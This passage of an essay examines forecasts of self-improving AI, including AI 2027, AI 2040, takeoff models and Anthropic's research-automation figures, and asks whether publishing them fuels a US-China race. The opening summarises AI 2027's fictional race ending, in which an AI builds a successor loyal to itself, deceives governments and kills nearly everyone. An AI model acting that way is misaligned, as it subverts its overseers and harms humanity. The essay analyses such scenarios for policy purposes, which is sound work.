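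- In the "race" ending, the committee fears losing its lead and carries on. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself, gains the trust of both governments, and kills nearly everyone in 2030.
- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the agent out and returns to an older system whose reasoning people can read. The company builds safer successors from it and keeps control of them, but a very small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

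AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the race ending first because they thought it more likely, then added the slowdown as a more hopeful path. They recommended neither. Within about a year, millions of people had read the scenario. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Critics soon argued that such stories encourage the race they warn about.

*AI 2027* comes a little closer to a technical insight than the takeoff models, because it names two methods that help OpenBrain's agents improve. One lets a model reason in streams of numbers instead of written words. The other has a model spend a long time on a problem and then trains its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Researchers at Meta had published work on the first in 2024, and Paul Christiano had proposed the second several years before. *AI 2027* does not explain how to make either work at scale, which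 is what an engineer would need to know.

### Dates that moved in both directions

When the *AI 2027* team began writing in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2027. By the time they published, it was 2028, and his colleagues' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the year because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely one, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an unusually fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The title still drew attention to 2027, even though the team thought a later date more likely than not.

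Kokotajlo and Lifland have publicly revised their dates several times since *AI 2027*. Their forecasts now use milestones defined by what a company would be willing to give up. For example, a company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's model, released around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers reported that they had pushed back their predictions, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in the coverage. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

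In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, that is, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% as more data came in.

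In August 2026, an update by the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% and introduced another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speedup above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

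The starting numbers are uncertain. The update cites a METR study that measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The speedup reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The team was somewhat reassured that extrapolations from this speedup, from company revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete all gave similar dates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

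The story had predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but in the update the team said they saw no sign of this. They had been about right that the best Chinese models would lag six months behind, since one analysis put the gap at seven. They also changed their takeoff model to account for the time it takes to train a new system, the delay Ord had emphasised, and it now predicts a somewhat slower takeoff.

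In November, the team moved its forecast dates much earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They reach that milestone roughly when a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

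That is a large change to base on a single estimate for one company, and METR itself thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The team published quickly because the subject seemed urgent, and said that their modelling might contain errors. But they were willing to move their dates later as well as earlier, which suggests that they weren't only trying to cause alarm. Anyone can put their own numbers into the model on its website. The inputs include how fast AI is improving at choosing which experiments to run, but the model doesn't show how to make AI better at this.

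### Figures from inside a developer

Outside forecasters have to guess how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of those companies, forecast a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, which included figures that Anthropic had not released before.

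Some of the figures are better evidence about recursive self-improvement than others. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a more controlled test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautioned that real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program is.

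Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. So the models often suggested a better option when researchers made mistakes, but they were still far from replacing good researchers.

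In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August, up from 1% in March.

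Anthropic described three possible futures, in which progress stalls, people keep directing research that AI mostly carries out, or AI starts building its own successors. It thought the evidence pointed towards the second. It had also noticed that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, a limit that the takeoff models include.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected to slow down or stop temporarily if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described this less conditionally, reporting that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

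Anthropic published the results of these tests without describing how it trained the models, so an engineer couldn't use the article to reproduce them. But, as with the atomic bomb, the news that something works can be useful without the method, and Anthropic's figures might reassure an investor that automating research pays off. Anthropic's closest competitors probably learned less from them, because they were already using AI agents in their own research.

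OpenAI had taken a similar view of openness in December 2025, when it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). If OpenAI meant sharing measurements and warnings, its view is compatible with MIRI's 2018 policy of withholding methods.

### From prediction to planning

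*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", recommends a way to avoid both endings of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. In the scenario, companies are on course to create superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making AI safe and distributing its benefits widely.

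*Plan A* describes a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it a wish list and a positive vision.

*AI 2040* uses the same form as *AI 2027* but gives readers something to aim for. Karnofsky had suggested in 2023 that a realistic picture of the world after an explosion of technology might make people want to slow down, and *AI 2040* is one of the most detailed attempts at such a picture. The plan is about how governments could delay self-improving AI, so it contains little that would help somebody build it. The research for it did lead the team to use their takeoff model to simulate how the leading AI is trained. This lets them estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow AI development,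 which is more useful to a regulator than to a developer.

By September 2026 the discussion had spread well beyond the forecasters who started it. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent pioneers of modern AI, Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Pachocki of OpenAI also signed it, as did Clark and the economist Anton Korinek, who both have posts at Anthropic. So people at two companies that are trying to automate AI research were asking governments to monitor that research, prepare ways to constrain it and plan for its effects.

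Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would occupy a person for up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be optimistic for the first such systems. Eth and Davidson had pointed out that an early automated researcher might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought.

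Chan and colleagues' paper is probably the least useful of these publications to an engineer, because it relies on evidence that was already public and describes the loop only in general terms. OpenAI already knows how many tokens it can generate. The paper's recommendations are addressed to governments, which may not have known that one company could soon have the equivalent of millions of researchers.

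## The argument that the attention cost had already been paid

A forecast meant to help governments prepare may also draw the attention of developers, investors and rival states to self-improving AI. The main reply to this worry is that the people who could build it were already thinking about it, so that harm had already happened. Forecasters have rarely made this argument in writing. The clearest versions come from people defending something slightly different, namely a post about scaling up language models and the results of tests on those models.

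### A post that was already public

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted *Are We in an AI Overhang?* on LessWrong. By "overhang" he meant a period when people could build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. He worried that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, would prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects a hundred times larger, perhaps within months. A company that believed him had a reason to spend far more on training, and soon.

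A LessWrong moderator wanted to recommend the post to the site's readers, but feared that promoting the idea might encourage AI companies to scale up without concern for safety. After talking to several people, the moderator decided the added risk was small. A reader asked why, and the moderator gave a mix of reasons.

Many people in machine learning already held Jones's view, so having slightly fewer of them would make little difference, but a good summary could create common knowledge and help people coordinate. If this post didn't spread, a later one that paid less attention to safety would probably take its place. The recommendation would also go mostly to people who cared about safety, and everyone else could already find the post on other technology sites.

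That last reason is a good one for the moderator, who only had to decide whether to promote something already public. It would not have justified Jones's decision to publish, because his own post made the ideas public. The claim that many researchers already agreed with him could have justified both decisions, but it rested on the moderator's impression of the field.

### Christiano on sharing test results

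Paul Christiano gave a much fuller defence of openness in the summer of 2023. By then he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team (now METR) tested whether language models could do dangerous things. The team asked him to explain his views publicly because some people who worried about an AI takeover thought measuring AI's abilities might do more harm than good.

Christiano wanted people to share what existing systems could and couldn't do, especially language models working as agents, which take many steps towards a goal. This included the test tasks, the results, and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that sharing had downsides, since people who underestimate AI may invest more once they learn what it can do, and better tests may help researchers make progress.

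But he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large. Developers who underestimate their own systems will guard them poorly, and may wrongly assume that a system can't tell a test from real use. Governments need to know what AI can do because their response largely depends on it. He thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

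He argued that drawing more attention to AI would do little harm, partly because the people who mattered most were already interested. Many developers were scaling up AI as fast as they could and were short of chips, money and trained scientists, so each additional enthusiast would speed things up less. Developers also worked with language models every day and had a good intuitive sense of them, so they would learn little from a published test result that could be very informative to an official or a scientist in another field.

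He also doubted that single insights made much difference to the date. For example, several people independently discovered chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. When people told him how much some product, idea or news story had accelerated AI, he often felt that their explanations added up to far more than 100% of the variation in the speed of progress.

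Another of Christiano's reasons, which does not depend on the existing level of attention, is that early investment uses up easy improvements and leaves fewer for later. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, later progress would be half a day slower. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers once they had very powerful systems to study. On these numbers, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost in 2023. He thought the time recovered could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0.1, researchers would lose the equivalent of 0.8 days, and at 0.9 they would gain 0.8. For policy, he expected later days to be worth much more than double, which would make the exchange more attractive.

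Faster progress now is offset by slower progress later only for some kinds of investment. Christiano expected the opposite for increases in the quantity and quality of computing power, where gaining a day now would speed up progress further later. A forecast that persuaded investors to pay for new chip factories would therefore be more harmful than one that persuaded them to hire programmers.

Readers mostly disputed what Christiano said about agents. He thought that agents built from steps people could read were an unusually safe kind of AI, so he didn't much mind if his information improved them. One critic expected developers to train agents end to end on long, complicated tasks instead, which would make them harder to inspect, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another reader agreed, and pointed out that a person could doubt Christiano's view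 of agents and still accept the rest of his case.

Another commenter thought the most important question was what people would have done anyway. If somebody is about to release a dangerous kind of agent, testing a similar one first under controlled conditions is a clear improvement. Building a better one that nobody else would have tried is probably a bad idea. The commenter added that this reasoning can fail when several labs each build something only because they expect the others to. Forecasts of a race could help create that expectation.

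Christiano also considered whether anyone had the right to decide this alone, which Bostrom and colleagues had called the unilateralist's curse. He agreed that small groups should not act against a consensus about risk. But he believed that most safety researchers supported sharing this information, and said he would be more doubtful if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it. He thought silence was also risky, because keeping the public ignorant could end in catastrophe too.

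The evaluations team was more cautious than Christiano. At about the same time, it published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out transcripts and details of the agents it had built. He thought it should eventually release considerably more.

His ratio of five or ten to one doesn't apply to forecasts of recursive self-improvement. A test result describes a system that exists, so it usually corrects mistaken beliefs, while a forecast can introduce new ones. But most forecasts also contain less that an engineer could use. His point about audiences applies better, because people outside the field have more to learn from a forecast than people who are trying to make it come true.

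### What the forecasters said

Daniel Kokotajlo has come closest to making this argument about forecasts. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast interview, he said that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had set out to build superintelligence, knowing from the start that it could lead to utopia or extinction, and that their employees had been discussing it for years. In 2025 he also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that *AI 2027* would seem less wild to the companies' employees than to other people, because many of the employees expected something like it.

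He made these remarks to show that the story deserved to be taken seriously. In the second interview he didn't discuss whether publishing it might speed up the race, so his comments are not an answer to that worry. He did say that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". Lifland told Frazier that writing the scenario had helped the team discover what they expected, and that society was nowhere near attentive enough.

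Wanting to alert the world is in some tension with claiming that a forecast adds little attention. The two are consistent only if the new attention comes mainly from people who would respond with caution. For that to be true, employees of the leading labs would have to be paying attention already, while voters and regulators were not.

A reader raised a different harm with an *AI 2027* author. The reader thought that such scenarios could damage people's mental health, and suggested that outside experts should vouch for them before release. The author replied in writing that the top priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly, and offered to reduce the distress in ways that did not compromise this. The author also mentioned that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, had read a draft and liked it. The labs' familiarity with the subject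 does not reduce this harm, because the scenarios can still frighten readers who are new to it.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander called the scenario "a valuable contribution to the discussion", which is a claim about its benefits. In the main text, Eth and Davidson presented their 2025 takeoff model without defending the decision to publish it. Alexander, Eth, Davidson and Leopold Aschenbrenner are not known to have stated the argument. They may have thought it too obvious to write down, had other reasons for publishing, or never thought the risk was serious.

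By 2026 Kokotajlo was arguing for openness on different grounds. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, *Plan A* would require the most advanced training centres to publish their architectures and training methods. The plan relies on its ban on a runaway intelligence explosion for protection, so it would not matter whether the published methods were new.

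### Four premises

Put together from these statements, the argument for publishing forecasts goes like this:

1. A forecast of self-improving AI does harm mainly by drawing attention to it.
2. The people who are able to build it are already paying close attention.
3. One more forecast, even a detailed one, adds little to that attention.
4. Public forecasts still have benefits to offer, such as better criticism and earlier preparation.

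If all four are true, researchers should publish.

Attention is probably the main source of harm, since the published models and scenarios contain little engineering. But a forecast can also change what people believe about something they noticed long ago. A lab director who has thought about recursive self-improvement for a decade might still learn from a takeoff model that a three-month lead could be decisive.

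A mathematical model of AI races, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why this belief matters. In the model, a race is decisive if additional investment in capability is very likely to bring victory. When investment makes little difference, competitors have no reason to take risks, and the race is safe whatever they know about each other. A moderately decisive race is most dangerous when each competitor knows only its own capabilities, so publishing them makes the race safer. But a highly decisive race is most dangerous when all competitors know each other's capabilities. A forecast of a very fast takeoff implies that the race is highly decisive. Competitors who believe it may act accordingly, even though they have learned nothing new about how to build AI.

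A defender could answer that many of these forecasts also describe the winner losing control of its AI. A company that believed this part would have less reason to try to win. So the harm depends on which parts of a forecast readers believe, and their earlier interest in AI doesn't determine which parts they believe.

### How the labs came to know

By 2025 the heads of the leading labs were paying attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that June about what would follow if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. According to Fortune (2025), he described the help that AI was already giving them as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Eth and Davidson could hardly have alerted him to the idea by publishing their equations.

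But some of these people had become interested in AGI partly because of the writers who were worried about them. On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), which reprints the message, treats it as part of a public quarrel between the two men.

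Altman had a stake in the matter, since Yudkowsky was warning that people like Altman might get everyone killed, and Altman's message cast Yudkowsky as partly responsible. Nobody could verify that one person had accelerated AGI more than anyone else. But Altman was well placed to know what had interested him in AGI and why he helped start OpenAI, so his message is some evidence on those points.

Several accounts support what he said about DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis pitched the company to venture capitalists in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He later recalled that "people were quite confused", according to McDowell (2026). JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him nervously taking the stage in San Francisco in August 2010 to talk about different approaches to building AGI.

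LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and secured his backing at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. *DeepMind and Google* reports that the company raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

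At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Karnofsky later worried about listeners who miss the warning about AI's dangers, but Thiel seems to have heard it and still worried more about delay.

Interest then spread from one rich person to another. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, has said that his investment fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind. Elon Musk invested too. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, says that Musk bragged about his stake to Larry Page of Google, which may have helped lead Google to buy the company. Altman recalled in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that, as late as 2014, AGI was so far outside the mainstream that pursuing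 it could ruin a career.

The leaders of two major labs knew about the idea long before *AI 2027* came out, in part because the safety community had spent years explaining it and introducing people to one another. This supports the argument, but awkwardly, because the community's earlier work does appear to have drawn attention to the idea.

It is much less clear how much harm the attention did. Thiel already believed in AGI and Hassabis already had a plan, so the conference only introduced them to each other. Without that introduction, Hassabis might have found another investor a year later, or given up. One commenter on Alexander's blog thought that people concerned about AI risk greatly overrated how well known they had been before about 2022. The commenter did not believe that Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities had been listening, and had recently heard a very knowledgeable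 doctoral student ask what alignment was.

A LessWrong commenter thought that Yudkowsky's influence on the labs had been beneficial. The commenter expected that without it, AGI would have come from finance, or from large companies with no particular interest in safety. The commenter considered DeepMind and OpenAI better than that, though not ideal. There is little evidence either way, because those other companies never got the chance to lead the field.

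The episode also shows the risk of listing the people who could build self-improving AI and checking whether they know about it. A list made in 2009 would have missed DeepMind, which didn't exist yet. One investor supplied 70% of its first funding, and a single investor's interest would hardly have registered in any measure of public attention.

The strongest reply is that starting a lab now costs far more. In 2010, an investor with £1.4 million could help start a leading AI company, but today that sum would not pay for one large training run. A forecast is therefore less likely to inspire an unknown founder to overtake OpenAI. However, governments and large companies that are behind in the race can still afford to compete whenever they decide that AI is important enough.

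### Knowing about an idea and acting on it

Bostrom's attention hazard applies even to readers who already know the idea. A minister may have heard of an intelligence explosion years ago and considered it a remote risk, like an asteroid strike. The same minister could react differently to a forecast that predicts one before the next election.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have seen informed people change their minds after working through the details. They ran exercises in which participants spent a couple of hours writing down how they expected the next few decades of AI to go. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that several people shortened their timelines as a result. They had written down the advances they expected soon, then a gap of about 15 years, then superintelligence, and realised that they couldn't explain the gap. They presumably knew the basic idea before they arrived. Reading someone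 else's scenario may be less persuasive than writing one, but this effect is the reason for publishing scenarios, and it could also change the mind of a reader who wants to race.

Governments are the clearest case of people who know about AI but have not acted on everything they know. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many governments were already waking up, and that "there's degrees of wakeup". He expected them eventually to see another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they might see a rival's nuclear programme. One reader remarked that Vladimir Putin had apparently thought AI existentially important since 2017 but had not behaved accordingly. The reader suspected that advisers in China and the United States were already making the case to their leaders. If so, those leaders had heard the argument but had not yet changed their priorities very much.

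A defender of openness could accept all this and still think that forecasts make little difference. ChatGPT, the labs' revenue and their chief executives' announcements have probably done far more than any scenario to draw attention to AI. Christiano has complained about explanations that add up to more than 100%, and by the same reasoning, if products and profits explain most of the interest in AI, forecasts can explain only a small share.

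A small share can still matter. Suppose a hundred researchers each publish a forecast, and each correctly believes that theirs will increase investment by only 0.05%. Together they increase it by about 5%. A researcher who stays silent prevents only their own 0.05%, so each should weigh that increase against the benefit of a single forecast, which is probably small as well. It is easy to dismiss the harm of one more forecast as negligible while crediting it with the benefits of all hundred.

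Attention also does not always have less effect as it accumulates. Christiano's diminishing returns make sense for labs that are short of chips and scientists. But a cabinet that has yet to decide whether to fund a national AI project may show no reaction to three forecasts, and then a fourth may persuade the majority. The "wakeup" in Davidson's model is a similar jump. People close to such a threshold are the most sensitive to further attention, although they have already received a lot of it.

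### What earlier harm can justify

The argument is sound if it compares the additional harm of publishing with the additional good. Past attention is relevant because it helps predict how readers will react now. Altman, for example, would probably react only slightly to another paper on recursive self-improvement.

The argument becomes unsound when somebody treats the earlier harm as permission to publish. If the debates of the 2000s helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI, a researcher who stayed silent in 2025 could not undo that, so the earlier harm should not count for or against a new forecast. But if the new forecast would lead one more country to join the race, that would be a new harm, however many labs were already in it.

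For the same reason, a person can favour openness now without approving of the earlier publications. The commenter who called it clearly right to have published the idea of recursive self-improvement was judging whether the benefits outweighed the harm of first drawing attention to it. Someone who considers that publication a disaster could still support *AI 2027* because a scenario could do little further harm. Someone could also approve of the earlier essays but object to a new forecast if it was likely to reach more dangerous readers.

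If everyone has already heard the argument, regulators may learn as little from another forecast as labs do, so the benefits of publishing need as much scrutiny as the harms. The case for publishing is strongest when the people who could make AI safer know less than the people building it, the gap Christiano described. A technical paper read only by AI researchers does little to close that gap. A popular scenario may do more, but it is also more likely to reach a government that wants to win the AI race.

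### An example with invented numbers

The following example shows how the argument can be right about the leading labs and still give the wrong answer. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a research group is considering whether to publish a scenario, and that it would affect yearly spending on advanced AI as follows:

| Readers | Spending before | Increase due to the scenario | Extra spending |
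|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | $200 billion | 0.1% | $0.2 billion |
| Slower firms | $40 billion | 5% | $2 billion |
| States | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |

The leading labs do most of the spending and hardly react, as the argument implies. But total spending rises by $4.2 billion, and more than 95% of the increase comes from slower firms and states.

Suppose also that each extra billion raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. Some of this is because AI arrives sooner. The rest is because the leading labs, though unmoved by the scenario itself, cut their safety tests short to stay ahead when their rivals spend more. The total harm is 4.2 × 0.02, or 0.084 percentage points.

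But the scenario may also persuade governments to adopt safeguards that would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If it makes them one percentage point more likely to do so, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 percentage points. This slightly outweighs the cost, so the group should publish.

If the scenario makes the safeguards only half a percentage point more likely, the benefit falls to 0.05 points and publishing does more harm than good. A researcher who considered only the leading labs would miss this, because their extra $0.2 billion does 0.004 points of harm and the benefit would appear to be more than 12 times as large.

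The group might improve the result by rewriting the scenario. Suppose that a better explanation of how the winner of a race could lose control reduces the reaction of slower firms from 5% to 3%, and that of states from 10% to 4%. Extra spending would then be $0.2 billion from the leading labs, $1.2 billion from slower firms and $0.8 billion from states. The total of $2.2 billion would do 0.044 points of harm, which is less than even the smaller benefit of 0.05 points, so the group should publish.

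The calculation changes for later scenarios. By the tenth one on the same theme, the extra spending might have dropped to a quarter of the original $4.2 billion, which would do 0.021 points of harm. That would fit the argument that each new scenario attracts less attention. But if the benefit had dropped to a tenth of the original 0.1 points, it would be only 0.01 points, and the tenth scenario would do about twice as much harm as good.

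The group could add that earlier writers had raised the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points when they inspired people to found the leading labs, but that figure would not change any of these results. The group would do better to find out how states and slower firms are likely to react, which is hard to predict from the leading labs' long familiarity with the idea.

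## Whether open forecasts fed the race or helped to slow it

An official who reads *AI 2027* might conclude that nobody should build self-improving AI yet, or that the United States must build it before China does. Critics of open forecasting expect most readers in power to draw the second conclusion. If they are right, people in government and industry will have used the forecasts to argue for more spending and less regulation, and China will have begun to compete harder because Americans kept announcing a race. Defenders expect the forecasts to make readers cautious. If so, some officials and developers will have cited the forecasts when asking for safeguards or delay.

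By late 2026, talk of an AI race was common in Washington and demand for a slowdown was growing. But some of the race talk predated the forecasts, and the people who asked for a slowdown mostly gave reasons other than the forecasts.

### Race talk before the scenarios

Researchers at Cambridge were worrying about the effects of talk of an AI race in 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But a narrative can be dangerous even if it starts out false. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they may speed up. Chinese officials may speed up in response, giving the Americans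 good evidence that China is racing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that the belief was mostly false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the actual race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

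Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from May 2026, reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. It also reports that China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The article's author had written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Public plans also can't rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to win, and they cite a news report from October 2025 that people there were starting to discuss superintelligence. They fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

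There is some direct testimony that American rhetoric does harm in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark about a government document, not a forecast.

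The race narrative predates Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and *AI 2027* (2025), so these forecasts did not create it. Transformer traces the narrative to 2017, when China released its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI.

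Many people also make the race argument without relying on an intelligence explosion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies appeal to national security to avoid regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to vague statements of principle. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules, an argument that could apply to cars or batteries as well.

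### What the forecasts may have added

According to Transformer, three further ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Safety researchers had spent years developing all three. Together they turned a general rivalry into a race that a lead of a few months might decide. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China.

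This is probably the best evidence that ideas from the safety community fed the contest. But some of those ideas reached officials through people as well as publications. Open Philanthropy funded two research organisations that advised the government, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (It also funds Transformer, as the article discloses.) An official can learn about fast takeoff from a colleague in a private meeting even if forecasters say nothing in public.

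It is also unclear whether the resulting policies sped up AI overall. The Biden administration's main response was to restrict China's access to advanced chips, starting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The restrictions were part of a race with China, but they were meant to slow its AI development.

Some forecasters wanted America to compete hard. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could "cash in" some of it to spend more time on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. Aschenbrenner soon launched a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he could also profit if his readers believed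 him.

About five months after his essays came out, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The critics would predict this sequence, but it doesn't show where the commission got the idea. Altman had reportedly made the Manhattan Project comparison to officials seven years earlier.

The change of administration in 2025 is a rough test of how much talk of a race depends on the forecasts. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the claim that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration kept talking about a race and redefined victory as getting the rest of the world to use American technology. So officials can want to race without believing in an intelligence explosion.

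Belief in the forecasts may still affect how officials conduct the race. Biden's officials took the prospect of imminent AGI seriously and tried to keep chips from China, while Trump's government has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. But the comparison is weak because the two administrations also listened to different companies. Nvidia opposed the restrictions, and Anthropic wanted them tightened.

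### The charge against AI 2027

One critic on LessWrong argued that *AI 2027* reads like a variation on OpenAI's business plan. The fictional OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo used to work, and it succeeds by acquiring more and more computing power. The critic pointed out that OpenAI would benefit enormously from the slowdown ending, in which the president uses emergency powers to shut down five rival American companies' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

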